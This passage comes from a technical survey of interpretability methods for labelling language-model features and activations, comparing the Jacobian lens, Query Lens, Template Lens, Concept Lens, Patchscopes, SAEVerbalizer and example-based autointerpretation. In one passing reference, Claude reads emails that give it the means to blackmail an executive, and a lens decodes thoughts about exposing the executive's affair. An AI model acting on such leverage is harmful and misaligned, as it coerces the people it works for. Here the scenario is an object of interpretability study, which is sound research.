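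The tuned lens also learns whatever correlations help to predict the output, whether or not the activation causes it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that on problems with unspoken intermediate steps, it tended to skip ahead to the answer. Their own method, the *Jacobian lens* or J-lens, measures causes instead. A *Jacobian* is a table of derivatives. Here, each entry gives the rate at which one number in a final activation changes when one number in an earlier activation changes slightly. For each layer *ℓ*, they average these tables:

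$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The average runs over 1,000 prompts, over every position *t* in them and over every position *t*′ from *t* onwards. It therefore covers what the model might write later as well as its next token. The result is one matrix per layer. To read an activation, one multiplies it by this matrix, then applies the normalisation and the unembedding matrix. For a single decoder vector, leaving out the normalisation, the scores are

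$$s=U^{\top}J_\ell\,d$$

If *J*ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, the J-lens is the same as the logit lens. In the example above, *J*ℓ swaps the coordinates, so the J-lens ranks "dog" first.

Real layers respond differently in different contexts. Averaging keeps the part of the response that many contexts share, but it can hide a clear pattern. If the layer swapped the coordinates in only half of all contexts, the average matrix would turn (0.6, 0.8) into (0.7, 0.7). The two words would tie, even though "dog" scores clearly higher in half of the contexts and "leash" in the other half.

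### From whole activations to single directions

Gurnee and colleagues built the J-lens to read whole activations, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one test, they told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. Partway through the sentence, "orange" was the J-lens's top token across a range of layers. In about the first third of the layers, the J-lens's token lists were noisy and mostly uninterpretable. In the last few layers, they closely matched those of the logit lens, which the researchers also found quite useful in practice.

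A label has to describe one of the many features that combine in an activation. The J-lens provides a direction for every token at every layer. The simpler way to compare a feature with these directions is to rank the tokens by the dot product of their directions with the feature's. The other is to approximate the feature as a sum of a few token directions, chosen one at a time. Once the sum includes "dog", adding "dogs" improves the approximation very little, so this method tends to list fewer near-synonyms than ranking does.

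Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, applied both methods to a direction whose meaning they already knew. For each of 31 languages, they took the average activation of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, when it answers as its usual assistant and subtracted the average when it plays a role. The first token in the sum was "recommendations" or "policies" in 26 languages, and "activities", "actions" or "subsidies" in four more. Ranking by dot product put nouns related to assistance at one end and Chinese literary terms at the other. These words make sense to someone who knows how the direction was made, but a reader given only "policies" would be unlikely to guess that the direction separates the usual assistant from a role the model plays. The directions also differed considerably between languages, with cosine similarities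 to the English one between 0.38 and 0.91, but little of this difference is visible in the top words.

For most SAE features, the J-lens may not produce a clear name. Gurnee and colleagues found that only a small fraction of decoder vectors pointed strongly towards a few token directions. The others were mostly features for syntax and low-level bookkeeping. A better lens wouldn't help much with these, because a feature for grammar doesn't promote any particular word.

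Even when a vector represents a nameable concept, its tokens may describe only a small part of the vector. Gurnee and colleagues made vectors for concepts from the activations just before the model answered "Tell me about…" prompts, then split each vector into a sum of 16 token directions and a remainder. The sum typically accounted for only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. They then asked the model to think of something in a category and name it. Swapping the sum for another concept's put the new concept among the five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when they swapped the remainder. The tokens therefore describe the part that governs what the model can say about the concept, while the remainder may serve other purposes.

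### What an average Jacobian measures

Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether the early layers lack content that the J-lens could read or whether the lens fails to read it. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, give mathematical reasons to expect failure. Let *h* be an activation and *f*(*h*) the average of the final activations at the same position and later ones. Among all rules that predict *f*(*h*) by multiplying *h* by a matrix and adding a constant, the one with the smallest squared error uses the matrix

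$$W^{*}=\mathrm{Cov}\big(f(h),h\big)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

If the activations follow a Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional form of the bell curve, a theorem by the statistician Charles Stein shows that this matrix equals the average Jacobian:

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)]=W^{*}$$

In that case, the J-lens is also the best linear prediction of the final activations. Otherwise the two matrices differ by

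$$W^{*}-\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(f(h)-\mathbb{E}f(h)\big)\,r(h)^{\top}\Big]$$

where *r*(*h*) measures how far the shape of the distribution at *h* departs from a Gaussian.

The average Jacobian and the best linear fit can differ by a factor of three even in one dimension. Let *f*(*h*) = *h*³, which has slope 3*h*². If *h* follows a standard normal distribution, the average slope and the slope of the best-fitting line are both 3. If *h* is instead always very close to 1 or −1, the average slope is still about 3, but the best-fitting line passes close to (−1, −1) and (1, 1), so its slope is about 1. In this second case, the average Jacobian accurately describes the effect of a very small change in *h* but overstates the overall relationship threefold. In a real model, it may overstate some directions more than others and so rank the wrong token first.

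A second error arises because even the best linear rule can't exactly match a curved function. Yan and colleagues measured both errors in Qwen3-8B and found that they shrink in layers closer to the output, which fits the noisy lists from early layers. They add the two squared errors to get a total, which is exact only for activations that vary equally and independently in every direction. They also found that a small share of position pairs dominates the average. When they kept only the strongest 20% of pairs, their score for recovering intermediate concepts, averaged over six tasks, rose from 18.7 to 22.1. Keeping only the strongest 1% lowered it to 16.5, so some of the weaker pairs carry useful information.

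On GPT-2, an attempt to replicate the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens failed. Each lens ranked the whole vocabulary, and the test measured how high the model's own next token came. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. It also did worse on the following five tokens, where it should have had an advantage. The first fit used only 30 stretches of text, but a refit on 150 changed little. A J-lens variant that kept only the largest 1% of its matrix's entries appeared to beat the logit lens at seven layers, but it produced only nine different top tokens across 60 prompts, all filler such as commas, which score well on this test because they are common.

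The result is weak evidence about much larger models, because the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2 and a lens can be poor at predicting the next token but good at finding intermediate concepts. But it does mean that anyone using a J-lens on a new model should first compare it with the logit lens, which takes far less compute. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) needed about 11 hours on one graphics processor to fit a J-lens for a model with 9 billion parameters, even with only a tenth of the usual number of prompts.

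He and colleagues also found that the text used to fit a J-lens affects which token ranks first. They fitted lenses for Ministral-3-8B on English text and on Chinese text, then applied both to the same activations. Depending on the layer, the top tokens differed on 64% to 100% of prompts, compared with 1% to 10% for two lenses fitted on different samples of the same language. In another model, Qwen3.5-9B, the English lens produced "London" for a question about the capital of the UK, and the Chinese lens produced the Chinese word for London. Either word would work as a feature label, since they mean the same thing, but an English label doesn't show that the model represents the concept in English.

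To see whether differing tokens had anything in common, He and colleagues trained an SAE on the columns of the unembedding matrix and used its features to break down each token's score. At one layer of Qwen3.5-9B, the English and Chinese lenses gave different top tokens for 51% of prompts, but the same feature contributed most to both top scores on 75%. The breakdown also helps with ambiguous tokens such as "bug", which has one column for both the insect and the software fault. Using eight features per meaning, they identified the right sense of an ambiguous word in about 90% of new contexts in Qwen3.5-2B, compared with 41% when they shuffled the training labels.

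### Following a feature in both directions

The other correction from 2026, *Query Lens* by Lee and colleagues, starts from individual features. It carries a feature's decoder vector forward to the output and its encoder vector back to the input, which gives a separate list of tokens for each.

Every layer contains two blocks, an attention block that moves information between positions and a block of neurons. Let *J*ₖ be the Jacobian of what block *k* adds. A small change *u* in the activation leaves the block as *u* plus the block's response, or (*I* + *J*ₖ)*u*, where *I* is the identity matrix. To find the feature's effect on the output, one applies this to every block after the feature:

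$$s_{\mathrm{out}}=U^{\top}\Big[\prod_{k\ \mathrm{after}\ \ell}(I+J_k)\Big]d$$

With two blocks, the product expands to

$$(I+J_2)(I+J_1)\,d=d+J_1d+J_2d+J_2J_1d$$

The first term is the direct effect, the only one the logit lens includes. The next two are each block's response to the feature, and the last is the second block's response to the first block's response. In the dog-and-leash example there is only one block, and its response is the (0.2, −0.2) that puts "dog" ahead. The number of terms doubles with every block, but a program can compute their sum without listing them by carrying a single vector through the blocks and adding each response as it goes. This takes about as much computation as running those layers once.

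For the input side, the same reasoning runs backwards. Let *e* be the encoder vector, *B* the product of the (*I* + *J*ₖ) for all blocks up to the feature's layer, and *z*ₜ the vector with which token *t* enters the model. If the text currently contains token *x*, the score of token *t* is

$$s_{\mathrm{in}}(t)=e^{\top}B\,\frac{z_t-z_x}{\|z_t-z_x\|}$$

This estimates how much the feature's activation would rise if *t* replaced *x*. Every replacement is scaled to the same length so that tokens with long vectors don't automatically score highest. The calculation uses the feature's value before the SAE's cut-off, because below the cut-off small changes to the input leave the activation at 0, so its derivative would contain no information.

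The coordinate swap also matters on the input side. Suppose it happens before the feature's layer and the encoder vector is (0.6, 0.8). The token "dog" enters the model as (1, 0) but reaches the feature as (0, 1), which gives a dot product of 0.8. "Leash" reaches it as (1, 0), which gives 0.6. Comparing the encoder vector directly with the tokens' input vectors would wrongly rank "leash" above "dog".

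### How many of the tokens are right

Lee and colleagues tested the methods on GPT-2 small and three newer small models, using the top 25 tokens as each feature's label. Their *input score*, which works like that of Arad and colleagues, is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that appear among those 25. The activating tokens come from at least 20 sentences, one from each.

To compute the *output score*, researchers steer the model with the feature at two strengths on 100 neutral openings, such as "Findings show that", and record how far each vocabulary token rises in the ranking of possible next tokens. The score is the fraction of the 25 tokens with the largest average rise that also appear in the label.

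The table gives average scores in percent. The logit lens scores are for the better of two variants, one using the encoder vector and one using the decoder vector. The TokenChange scores are for the best of three clamp values. For Query Lens, the input score comes from the encoder's list and the output score from the decoder's.

| Model | Input: logit lens | Input: TokenChange | Input: Query Lens | Output: logit lens | Output: TokenChange | Output: Query Lens |
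|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 11.7 | 31.5 | 39.3 | 12.6 | 13.6 | 15.2 |
| Gemma-3-270M | 2.1 | 10.1 | 21.8 | 6.1 | 9.7 | 10.6 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1.7 | 9.3 | 14.1 | 7.8 | 8.4 | 9.3 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 3.6 | 14.5 | 21.7 | 8.3 | 8.9 | 9.4 |

Query Lens has the highest score in every comparison. On the input side, it scores between three and ten times as high as the logit lens. On the output side, the gain is small, and the margins of error overlap for Gemma-3-1B and Qwen-3-1.7B. The two lists are not interchangeable, since on GPT-2 small the encoder's list contained only 2% of the tokens that steering promoted most. Someone who used that list to choose a feature for steering would learn almost nothing about the result.

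An output score of 15.2% means that fewer than four of the 25 tokens in the label are among the 25 that the feature promotes most. The logit lens gets about three. A random list would get almost none, since GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the labels do contain information. But most of their tokens are wrong by this test, so steering can't safely be expected to produce any particular token from the list.

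The score counts only exact matches. If a label lists "dog" and "puppy" while steering promotes "hound" and "canine", the score is zero, although a reader would see that the theme is right. Measuring the rise in rank also favours tokens that start low. A rare token that climbs from the middle of the ranking to near the top counts for more than a common one that moves from tenth place to first, even though the common one is more likely to appear in the text. The low scores therefore show that a list of promoted tokens is better evidence of a general theme than of particular words, not that 85% of the labels are wrong.

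Lee and colleagues also asked GPT-5-nano to rate from 0 to 10 how well each list centred on one theme. For lists from the decoder vector, Query Lens raised the average from 4.9 to 6.0 on GPT-2 small and from 5.1 to 7.0 on Qwen-3-1.7B. GPT-5-nano was given only the tokens, so a coherent list could still describe the feature wrongly. The lists stayed fairly stable when Lee and colleagues repeated the calculation on three samples of text from the same collection. The tokens found in all three runs made up at least 83% of those found in any. This test resembles He and colleagues' same-language comparison, and lists from samples in different languages might agree less.

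TokenChange's output score came close to Query Lens's, but only with the right clamp value. On Gemma-3-270M, clamping features to 1 gave an output score of 5.9%, and clamping them to 10 gave 9.7%. Switching features off instead of amplifying them gave only 2.8%, perhaps because most features are already inactive in most text.

The best method also depends on the feature's layer. In a separate test on Gemma-3-1B, which has 26 layers, Query Lens scored 4.6% on the output side at layer 7, and the logit lens scored 1.0%. At layer 22, the logit lens scored higher, at 18.3% to Query Lens's 15.6%. Few layers remain after layer 22, so most of the feature's effect is direct, and the Jacobians mainly add noise because they vary with context. A simpler version, which includes each block's response to the feature but not the blocks' responses to one another, did at least as well as the full version at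 all four layers tested. Choosing the best of the three methods for each feature would have added one to three percentage points, but Lee and colleagues could identify the best one only by steering with the feature and checking the result.

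## Concepts missing from the vocabulary

Since vocabulary lookup always returns a word, a feature whose right name isn't on the list gets a wrong label rather than a blank.

Suppose a feature responds to red balls and has the decoder vector (0.8, 0.6), while the list contains only "red" at (1, 0) and "ball" at (0, 1). The feature's cosine similarity is 0.80 with "red" and 0.60 with "ball", so lookup labels it "red". An entry for "red ball" at (0.71, 0.71) would have scored 0.99. The mistake is hard to spot because 0.80 is a high similarity and every image that activates the feature contains something red. It becomes apparent only when someone expects the feature to respond to red cars and it doesn't.

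A right label therefore depends on two probabilities, which multiply:

$$P(\text{right label})=P(\text{on the list})\times P(\text{ranked first}\mid\text{on the list})$$

The first factor is *coverage*, the share of the concepts needing names that are in the list. If the list contains half of them and lookup ranks 90% of those first, 45% of the labels are right. A perfect ranking would raise this only to 50%.

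The ranking can fail even for ordinary words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al.) describes a past-tense sentence that strongly activated a direction for past tense in the model, while the J-lens ranked the token "past" far down its list. The model represented the property, and its name was in the vocabulary, but a reader of the token list would not have found it.

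### What a list of tokens leaves out

The most obvious concepts missing from a language model's vocabulary are those whose names take more than one token. When Claude read emails that gave it the means to blackmail an executive, the J-lens, which has one direction per token, ranked the fragments "black" and "ext" near the top. For a question that depended on photosynthesis, its closest result was "phot". "Prompt injection" appears as two tokens, and the reader has to notice that they belong together. A label such as "black" is worse than an incomplete description, such as "red" for a red ball, because it could equally well be the start of "blackmail", "black hole" or "black coffee".

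Features for position and formatting have no name in the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues found separate features for the loop variable in a loop that counts down, the first digit of a page range in an academic citation, and section headers in papers. The top tokens for each feature were unrelated to what activated it. No token means "first digit of a page range", although the feature for it may well promote particular tokens.

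Lookup can also mislabel features that suppress words, because it takes the label from the top of the similarity list and the suppressed words are at the bottom. With the same two words as before, a feature with the vector (−1, −0.1) has a similarity of about −1.00 with "red" and −0.10 with "ball". Lookup labels it "ball", although its main effect is to make "red" less likely. Reading both ends of the list, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did, recovers "red", but the label also needs to state the direction of the effect.

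Some abstract features have no everyday word, such as Yoo and colleagues' direction between Qwen3-32B's usual assistant persona and the roles it plays. The list's language also matters, since English tokens alone would have missed the Chinese literary terms that best matched the role-playing end.

### Template Lens

The simplest remedy is to add the missing names to the list, but a phrase has no column in the unembedding matrix, so it needs a vector from somewhere else. Gurnee and colleagues built such vectors with a method they call *Template Lens*. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write short passages that end just before the word would appear. They ran the model on these passages and averaged its final activations. If *μ*_w is the average for word *w*, *μ* the average for all words, and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations, the word's direction is

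$$t_w=(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w-\mu)$$

The subtraction removes what all the passages share. The inverse matrix gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot anyway, and the small constant λ keeps the calculation stable.

On 126 prompts with an unspoken intermediate concept, the J-lens did much worse as the concept's name grew from one token to four, while Template Lens did about equally well at every length. Template Lens also decoded "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" as whole words. However, a few words kept appearing near the top on unrelated transcripts, so the researchers deleted them. A longer list can therefore introduce wrong labels.

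### Concept Lens

*Concept Lens*, the method in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026), makes a new list of candidates for every prompt instead of using a fixed list. It then computes a direction for each candidate.

Concept Lens begins with the J-lens's 100 highest-ranked tokens and uses up to 60 of them as possible first tokens of a longer name. Given the original prompt and one of these tokens, the model completes the name with at most three more tokens. Concept Lens keeps up to 25 candidates. In one example, the prompt asks for the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", but the model first has to identify the object as a black hole. The J-lens ranks "black" eighth, the model completes it to "black hole", and this candidate ends up ranked first.

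To get a direction for a candidate *C*, the researchers put it into a fixed text that tells the model to keep the concept in mind and then states that Paris is the capital of France. They read the activations during the statement about Paris. Since the statement never changes, whatever differs from one candidate to the next must come from the candidate:

$$v_C=\sum_t \alpha_t\,\big(h_t(C)-\mu_t\big)$$

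Here *h*ₜ(*C*) is the activation at position *t* of the statement, *μ*ₜ is its average over many concepts, and the weights *α*ₜ are larger at positions that worked well for single-token words. Concept Lens then converts this direction to the layer under study and ranks the candidates and the whole token vocabulary together by similarity to the activation.

Gong and colleagues tested this step on 500 words whose correct directions were known because each word is a single token. They split each word into two pieces, such as "air" and "port" for "airport", and fed the pieces to the models. The resulting direction was closest to the word's own direction in 98.0% to 99.8% of cases, compared with only 23.4% to 66.8% when they averaged the directions of the two pieces.

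The main test used 2,400 fill-in prompts like the one about the event horizon, on five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt depends on a concept that it doesn't name and that takes two to four tokens in all five vocabularies. The researchers counted a success if this concept reached the top ten at any layer in a wide middle range. They ran Concept Lens with the J-lens and with the *R-lens*, a variant by Blank, Bhatia and Nanda (2026) that reads early layers better. All figures are percentages of prompts.

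| Model | J-lens: target proposed | J-lens: top ten | J-lens: top ten if supplied | R-lens: target proposed | R-lens: top ten | R-lens: top ten if supplied | Template Lens: top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.2 | 44.3 | 91.9 | 63.6 | 61.9 | 95.9 | 19.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40.4 | 37.4 | 90.9 | 60.8 | 52.6 | 90.6 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.6 | 31.5 | 98.8 | 65.6 | 55.7 | 90.5 | 21.0 |
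| Qwen3.6-27B | 30.1 | 23.1 | 80.2 | 43.0 | 40.3 | 90.6 | 21.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 56.4 | 46.5 | 83.3 | 75.5 | 61.8 | 81.8 | 23.5 |

When the researchers supplied the target as a candidate, it reached the top ten for 80.2% to 98.8% of prompts. When Concept Lens had to find the target itself, the target reached the top ten for only 23.1% to 61.9%. Most failures therefore occurred because the target was missing from the candidates. Concept Lens averaged 36.6% with the J-lens and 54.5% with the R-lens, compared with 21.7% for Template Lens.

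For this comparison, Gong and colleagues gave Template Lens a list of 38,400 entries, which contained only 25.7% of the targets. Of the targets on the list, 77.4% to 91.4% reached the top ten, depending on the model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the two factors give

$$0.257\times 0.774\approx 0.199$$

which is the 19.9% in the table. Template Lens thus ranked most concepts well when it had them, but three quarters of the targets were not on its list. A list of single tokens would have contained none of them, because the researchers chose only longer names. The coverage figures therefore apply to hard cases and don't estimate how many concepts in general lack an entry.

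### How much of this carries over to features

All of these tests read whole activations rather than single features, and several of their conditions would be hard to meet when labelling a feature. For example, the tests counted a success at any of 26 to 52 layers, whereas an SAE feature belongs to a single layer. At one fixed layer of Qwen3.6-27B, Concept Lens put the target in its top ten for only 1.1% of prompts with the J-lens and 2.8% with the R-lens. That layer was an unlucky choice because it lies just before the range where the first tokens of most concepts become readable, but someone using an SAE trained there would have no other layer to read.

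Naming a feature also requires choosing a single label from the candidates. In a separate test, the model itself proposed candidates from each prompt, and the researchers kept only the prompts whose candidates included the target. With the R-lens, Concept Lens ranked the target in the top ten for 85.1% to 98.3% of these prompts, but first for only 20.1% to 47.9%.

The biggest difference is that Concept Lens uses the prompt. Without any clue from the activation, the models still proposed the target for 43.0% to 70.6% of prompts, and Qwen3.6-27B did better without the clue than with it. Some of the method's success therefore comes from inferring the target from the prompt. The ranking does depend on the activation, though. When Gong and colleagues kept the candidates but replaced the activation with one from a prompt about another concept, the share of targets ranked in the top ten fell from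 61.0–88.2% to 1.0–10.9%. The directions also have the expected effects. When they swapped one concept's direction for another's inside the model, the other concept's answer entered the ten most likely answers in 27.6% to 60.9% of trials, compared with less than 5% for random directions.

A decoder vector comes with no prompt, so a model given only the clue "black" has no context for choosing between "black hole" and "black coffee". The feature's top-activating examples could serve as the prompt, but the label would then depend partly on those examples and any biases in them. The scoring step is easier to transfer because it needs only a vector to compare with the candidates, though it would probably still confuse some similar names. On 37 pairs of concepts that share a first token, the method ranked the right concept higher for both prompts in 19 to 26 pairs, depending on the model. Random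 guessing would get about nine.

### Longer lists and combinations of words

CFM's multi-word entries and Sparse CLIP's 98,619 words show that longer lists are practical for image models. Chance matches are not the main obstacle. The highest cosine similarity that a random direction is likely to have with any of *V* other random directions in *n* dimensions is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln V}{n}}$$

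With 1,024 dimensions and 20,000 entries, this is about 0.14. Listing every ordered pair of those words would give 400 million entries but raise the value only to about 0.20. Real word vectors are far from random, and the closest competing entries are near-synonyms and words like those that Gurnee and colleagues had to delete.

The work of building a list grows faster than its coverage. Tripling Template Lens's list from 12,800 to 38,400 entries raised its coverage of the 2,400 targets from 10.8% to 25.7%. At 200 passages per entry, the longer list required more than seven million passages. Gong and colleagues put the total for one model at 20 to 30 hours on a graphics processor and $1,500 to $2,000 in text-generation fees. Including longer phrases would multiply the possible entries again, so no list will contain most of them.

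A sum of words can name a phrase that isn't on the list. The red-ball feature is exactly 0.8 times "red" plus 0.6 times "ball", and a label with both words is much better than "red" alone. But a sum has no word order, so "black hole" and "hole black" get the same vector. A sum also doesn't show how the words relate. As Gurnee and colleagues note, a list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't indicate that the spider has eight legs, and a feature active on red things and on balls could get the same sum as one for red balls.

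A model has more tokens than dimensions, so a long enough sum of token directions can usually reproduce any vector, including one that represents nothing nameable. Short sums avoid this problem but leave out most of the vector. In the models that Gurnee and colleagues studied, sums of up to 25 token directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variance of whole activations.

### Refusing to label

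Leaving some features blank would be more honest than giving each one its nearest word. For image models, the obvious rule is a minimum similarity, and Rao and colleagues dropped weakly matched features in one of their tests. Such a rule works well for a feature that resembles nothing on the list, and any positive minimum would reject "ball" for the feature that suppresses "red". But it can't catch the red-ball error, because a partly right name is often a good match. The minimum would have to be above 0.80, which would also reject Zaigrajew and colleagues' match for "smile", which scored only 0.59 even though the top images confirmed it.

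For language models, one can instead check whether a few tokens stand out from the rest. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied each feature's decoder vector by the J-lens to get token scores, then calculated the *excess kurtosis* of those scores. This statistic is 0 when the scores follow a bell curve and large when a few scores lie far from the others. A feature for numerical limits had an excess kurtosis of 20.9, and its top tokens were forms of "limit" in several languages. The features for loop variables, page ranges and section headers had values between 0.3 and 0.5.

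They used the statistic to sort features, but it could also serve as a rule for when to leave a label blank. Excluding features that simply promote the next token, at most about 15% of the dictionary passed their cut-off at any layer, so a strict rule would leave most features without a name from the vocabulary. That is probably right for the many features that track syntax and formatting. The rule would still accept "red" as the label for a feature that represents a red ball, because the scores for "red" and "ball" would both stand out.

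The cut-off also doesn't show why a feature failed. Gurnee and colleagues sometimes found top tokens that made no sense to them, and could not tell whether the cause was noise in the lens, a concept without a single-token name, or a real pattern they had failed to recognise. A blank label should mean only that no name was found on this list, since the feature may still have a meaning.

### Writing a description from the vector

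Another way around the limit is to have a language model describe the vector in free text instead of choosing from a list. *Patchscopes*, by Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024), and *SelfIE*, by Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), both insert an activation into a language model while it processes a request for a description. Both methods need little preparation. The model generates text as usual, so the description can be a phrase that nobody thought to list.

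The drawback is that a language model can write a fluent description of anything. Xilin Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026), who are not the Concept Lens team, showed in *Faithful-Patchscopes* that familiar word associations can override what the inserted activation represents. For instance, if a vector represented a purple banana, the description might call the banana yellow because text about bananas usually does. Gong and colleagues reduced this bias by recalibrating the model's token scores, but a reader who sees only the finished description can't tell which parts came from the vector. Concept Lens guards against this by scoring each candidate against the activation, regardless of how likely the model was to write it.

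The *Oracle Lens* of Gurnee and colleagues checks its phrases differently. It trains one model to propose short phrases for an activation and another to turn those phrases back into directions, then rewards the first model when the directions add up to approximately the original activation. On the blackmail emails, it produced phrases about exposing the executive's affair, while the J-lens gave only "black". Its phrases accounted for 31% of the activations' variance on average, after an adjustment that evens out the variation between directions. Gong and colleagues estimate that preparing such a system for one layer of Qwen3.6-27B takes 2,000 to 4,000 GPU hours.

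These methods were designed for whole activations. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained a language model to describe single SAE features. They gave the model a fixed request that ends "The target concept is:" and added the feature's decoder vector *d* to the activations at the last four positions of the request:

$$h'=h+0.2\,\bar n\,\frac{d}{\|d\|}$$

Here *n̄* is the average length of the activations at those positions, so every feature has the same strength relative to those activations. The layers after this point learned to produce a known explanation of the feature, taken from Neuronpedia, a public website of feature labels.

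Without training, Gemma-3-27B's descriptions agreed with the reference explanations for only 1.2% to 2.5% of features, so a model can't simply read off the meaning of a single decoder vector. On features chosen by the same standard as the training data, agreement rose to 36.4% after 1,500 training examples and 52.3% after 48,000. On two test sets chosen by a stricter standard, final agreement was 56.1% for features from the whole dictionary and 80.5% for low-numbered features, which tend to be more general because the SAE is a Matryoshka SAE.

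The trained model can name things that no token list contains. It labelled one feature "gu- prefix", and the feature was active at the start of unrelated words such as "guarana" and "gucci". When the researchers added vectors for rivers and for overflowing at once, the model wrote "river overflow", a combination that lookup misses. However, the researchers selected these cases by hand, and the agreement score is lenient. A language model judged whether the new description matched the reference, with instructions to accept broader, narrower and closely associated concepts, so "red" would agree with "red ball".

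Meng and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation can also agree with a reference and still be wrong. A language model writes Neuronpedia's explanations after reading each feature's top-activating examples, and many of these explanations are poor. Meng and colleagues inspected 200 random features from another layer of the same model. For 155 of them, the examples had no coherent pattern. Of the other 45, the existing explanation was accurate for 23 and inaccurate for 22, so only 11.5% of the sample had both a clear pattern and an accurate explanation.

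To avoid training on the bad ones, they had a language model keep only features with consistent examples and a specific explanation that fitted them. That probably removed many errors, but it restricted the test sets in the same way. The agreement scores therefore cover the features that are easiest to explain. The same language model also did the final judging, so a type of error it overlooks could pass both the filter and the test.

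SAEVerbalizer would inherit some limitations even if every training explanation were accurate. The explanations describe what activates a feature, so the model learns to predict, from the decoder vector, what someone would have written after reading the activating examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that is active on business competition and promotes the idea of war. For this feature, the training rewards "business competition", although the decoder vector produces the effect on the output. The filter also removed every feature without a coherent pattern, so the model had no examples of when to leave a label blank and, like vocabulary lookup, gives every feature a name.

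## Naming features from their top-activating examples

Most feature labels in use come from text that activates the feature, as did the explanations that SAEVerbalizer learned to reproduce. These labels can describe things that no vocabulary entry fits, such as the first digit of a page range. But each label is based on a few dozen examples from one collection of text or images (a *corpus*), which may not represent everything the feature responds to.

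### From a corpus to a label

Delphi, an open-source program from the research group EleutherAI, follows the usual steps. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran a model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of web text and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they picked 40 passages of 32 tokens, marked the active tokens and added their activation strengths. They gave these passages to an explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, and asked it for a short interpretation. One feature was active on "return", "circle back", "retreat" and "regression", and the explainer described these as words for movement or change, often a return or reversal. Labelling a million features this way would cost about $200.

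The short passages keep the cost down, but when a feature depends on text from a page earlier, they leave that text out. Paulo and colleagues expect their labels for such features to be poor. The passages also include only text on which the feature is active, so the explainer has to infer where the pattern stops.

Neuronpedia offers labels produced by several methods, and *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes two of them. In one, the explainer model receives the top five examples as a list of tokens, each with its activation value, and completes a sentence about what the neuron responds to. In the other, adapted from delphi, it receives the top 20 examples as ordinary text with the active tokens marked. Both methods use only the highest-ranked examples, whereas Paulo and colleagues sampled across the range of activation.

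The research lab Transluce labelled individual neurons of Llama-3.1 8B instead of SAE features. According to Feldhus and Kopf, it used GPT-4o mini and took its examples from chatbot conversations as well as web pages. The conversations probably help with neurons that respond to users' requests, which are rare in ordinary web text.

For image features, the explainer must accept images. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, showed GPT-4.1 images that activate a feature alongside images that don't, and had it describe the concept. To test the description, they had GPT-4.1 use it to sort new images into active and inactive ones. They scored the result with F1, which combines the share of active images found with the share of selected images that are active. Chance level in their tests is about 50%.

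Increasing the number of example images from one to 24 raised the score from 48% to 61% for synthetic faces, and by four to six points for tissue slides and satellite photographs. Showing the images in two grids, one of active and one of inactive images, worked best for faces, while showing them separately worked best for the other two collections. Meissen and colleagues suggest that faces are easier to compare in a grid because they are all aligned the same way.

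### Different corpora, different labels

A feature's top examples can show a clear pattern in one corpus and a completely different one in another. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a study of an early language model from Google. They looked up the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in several corpora. The top questions from the website Quora were about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia passages began with dates and described events, and the top sentences from novels described people taking things out of a briefcase or a pocket. The neurons they examined had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across four corpora.

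Suppose, for example, that a feature's activation is the first of two coordinates. In one corpus, questions about songs lie at (3, 5) and questions about mathematics at (1, 5). In another, dated events lie at (3, −5) and census figures at (1, −5). Questions about songs and dated events both have an activation of 3, so the top examples are all questions about songs in the first corpus and all dated events in the second. Bolukbasi and colleagues found a similar arrangement in BERT. Each corpus occupied its own region of the activation space, and sentences with similar meanings lay close together, so the sentences at the edge of a region tended to share a theme.

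They also tested random directions. Two annotators both found a pattern in 82% of the sets of ten top-activating sentences for these directions, compared with 80% for neurons and 14% for sets of randomly drawn sentences. A shared theme in ten examples is therefore weak evidence that the model uses a direction as a unit of meaning. SAE features may correspond to units of meaning more often than BERT's neurons do, but consistent top examples aren't enough to show this.

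The corpus also determines which features get a label. In an SAE with 131,000 features, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% were never active in their 10 million tokens of web text. With text closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% were never active. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) compares explanations from four corpora, but only for features that are active in all four. This makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out features that are active in only some of the corpora, for which the choice of corpus matters most.

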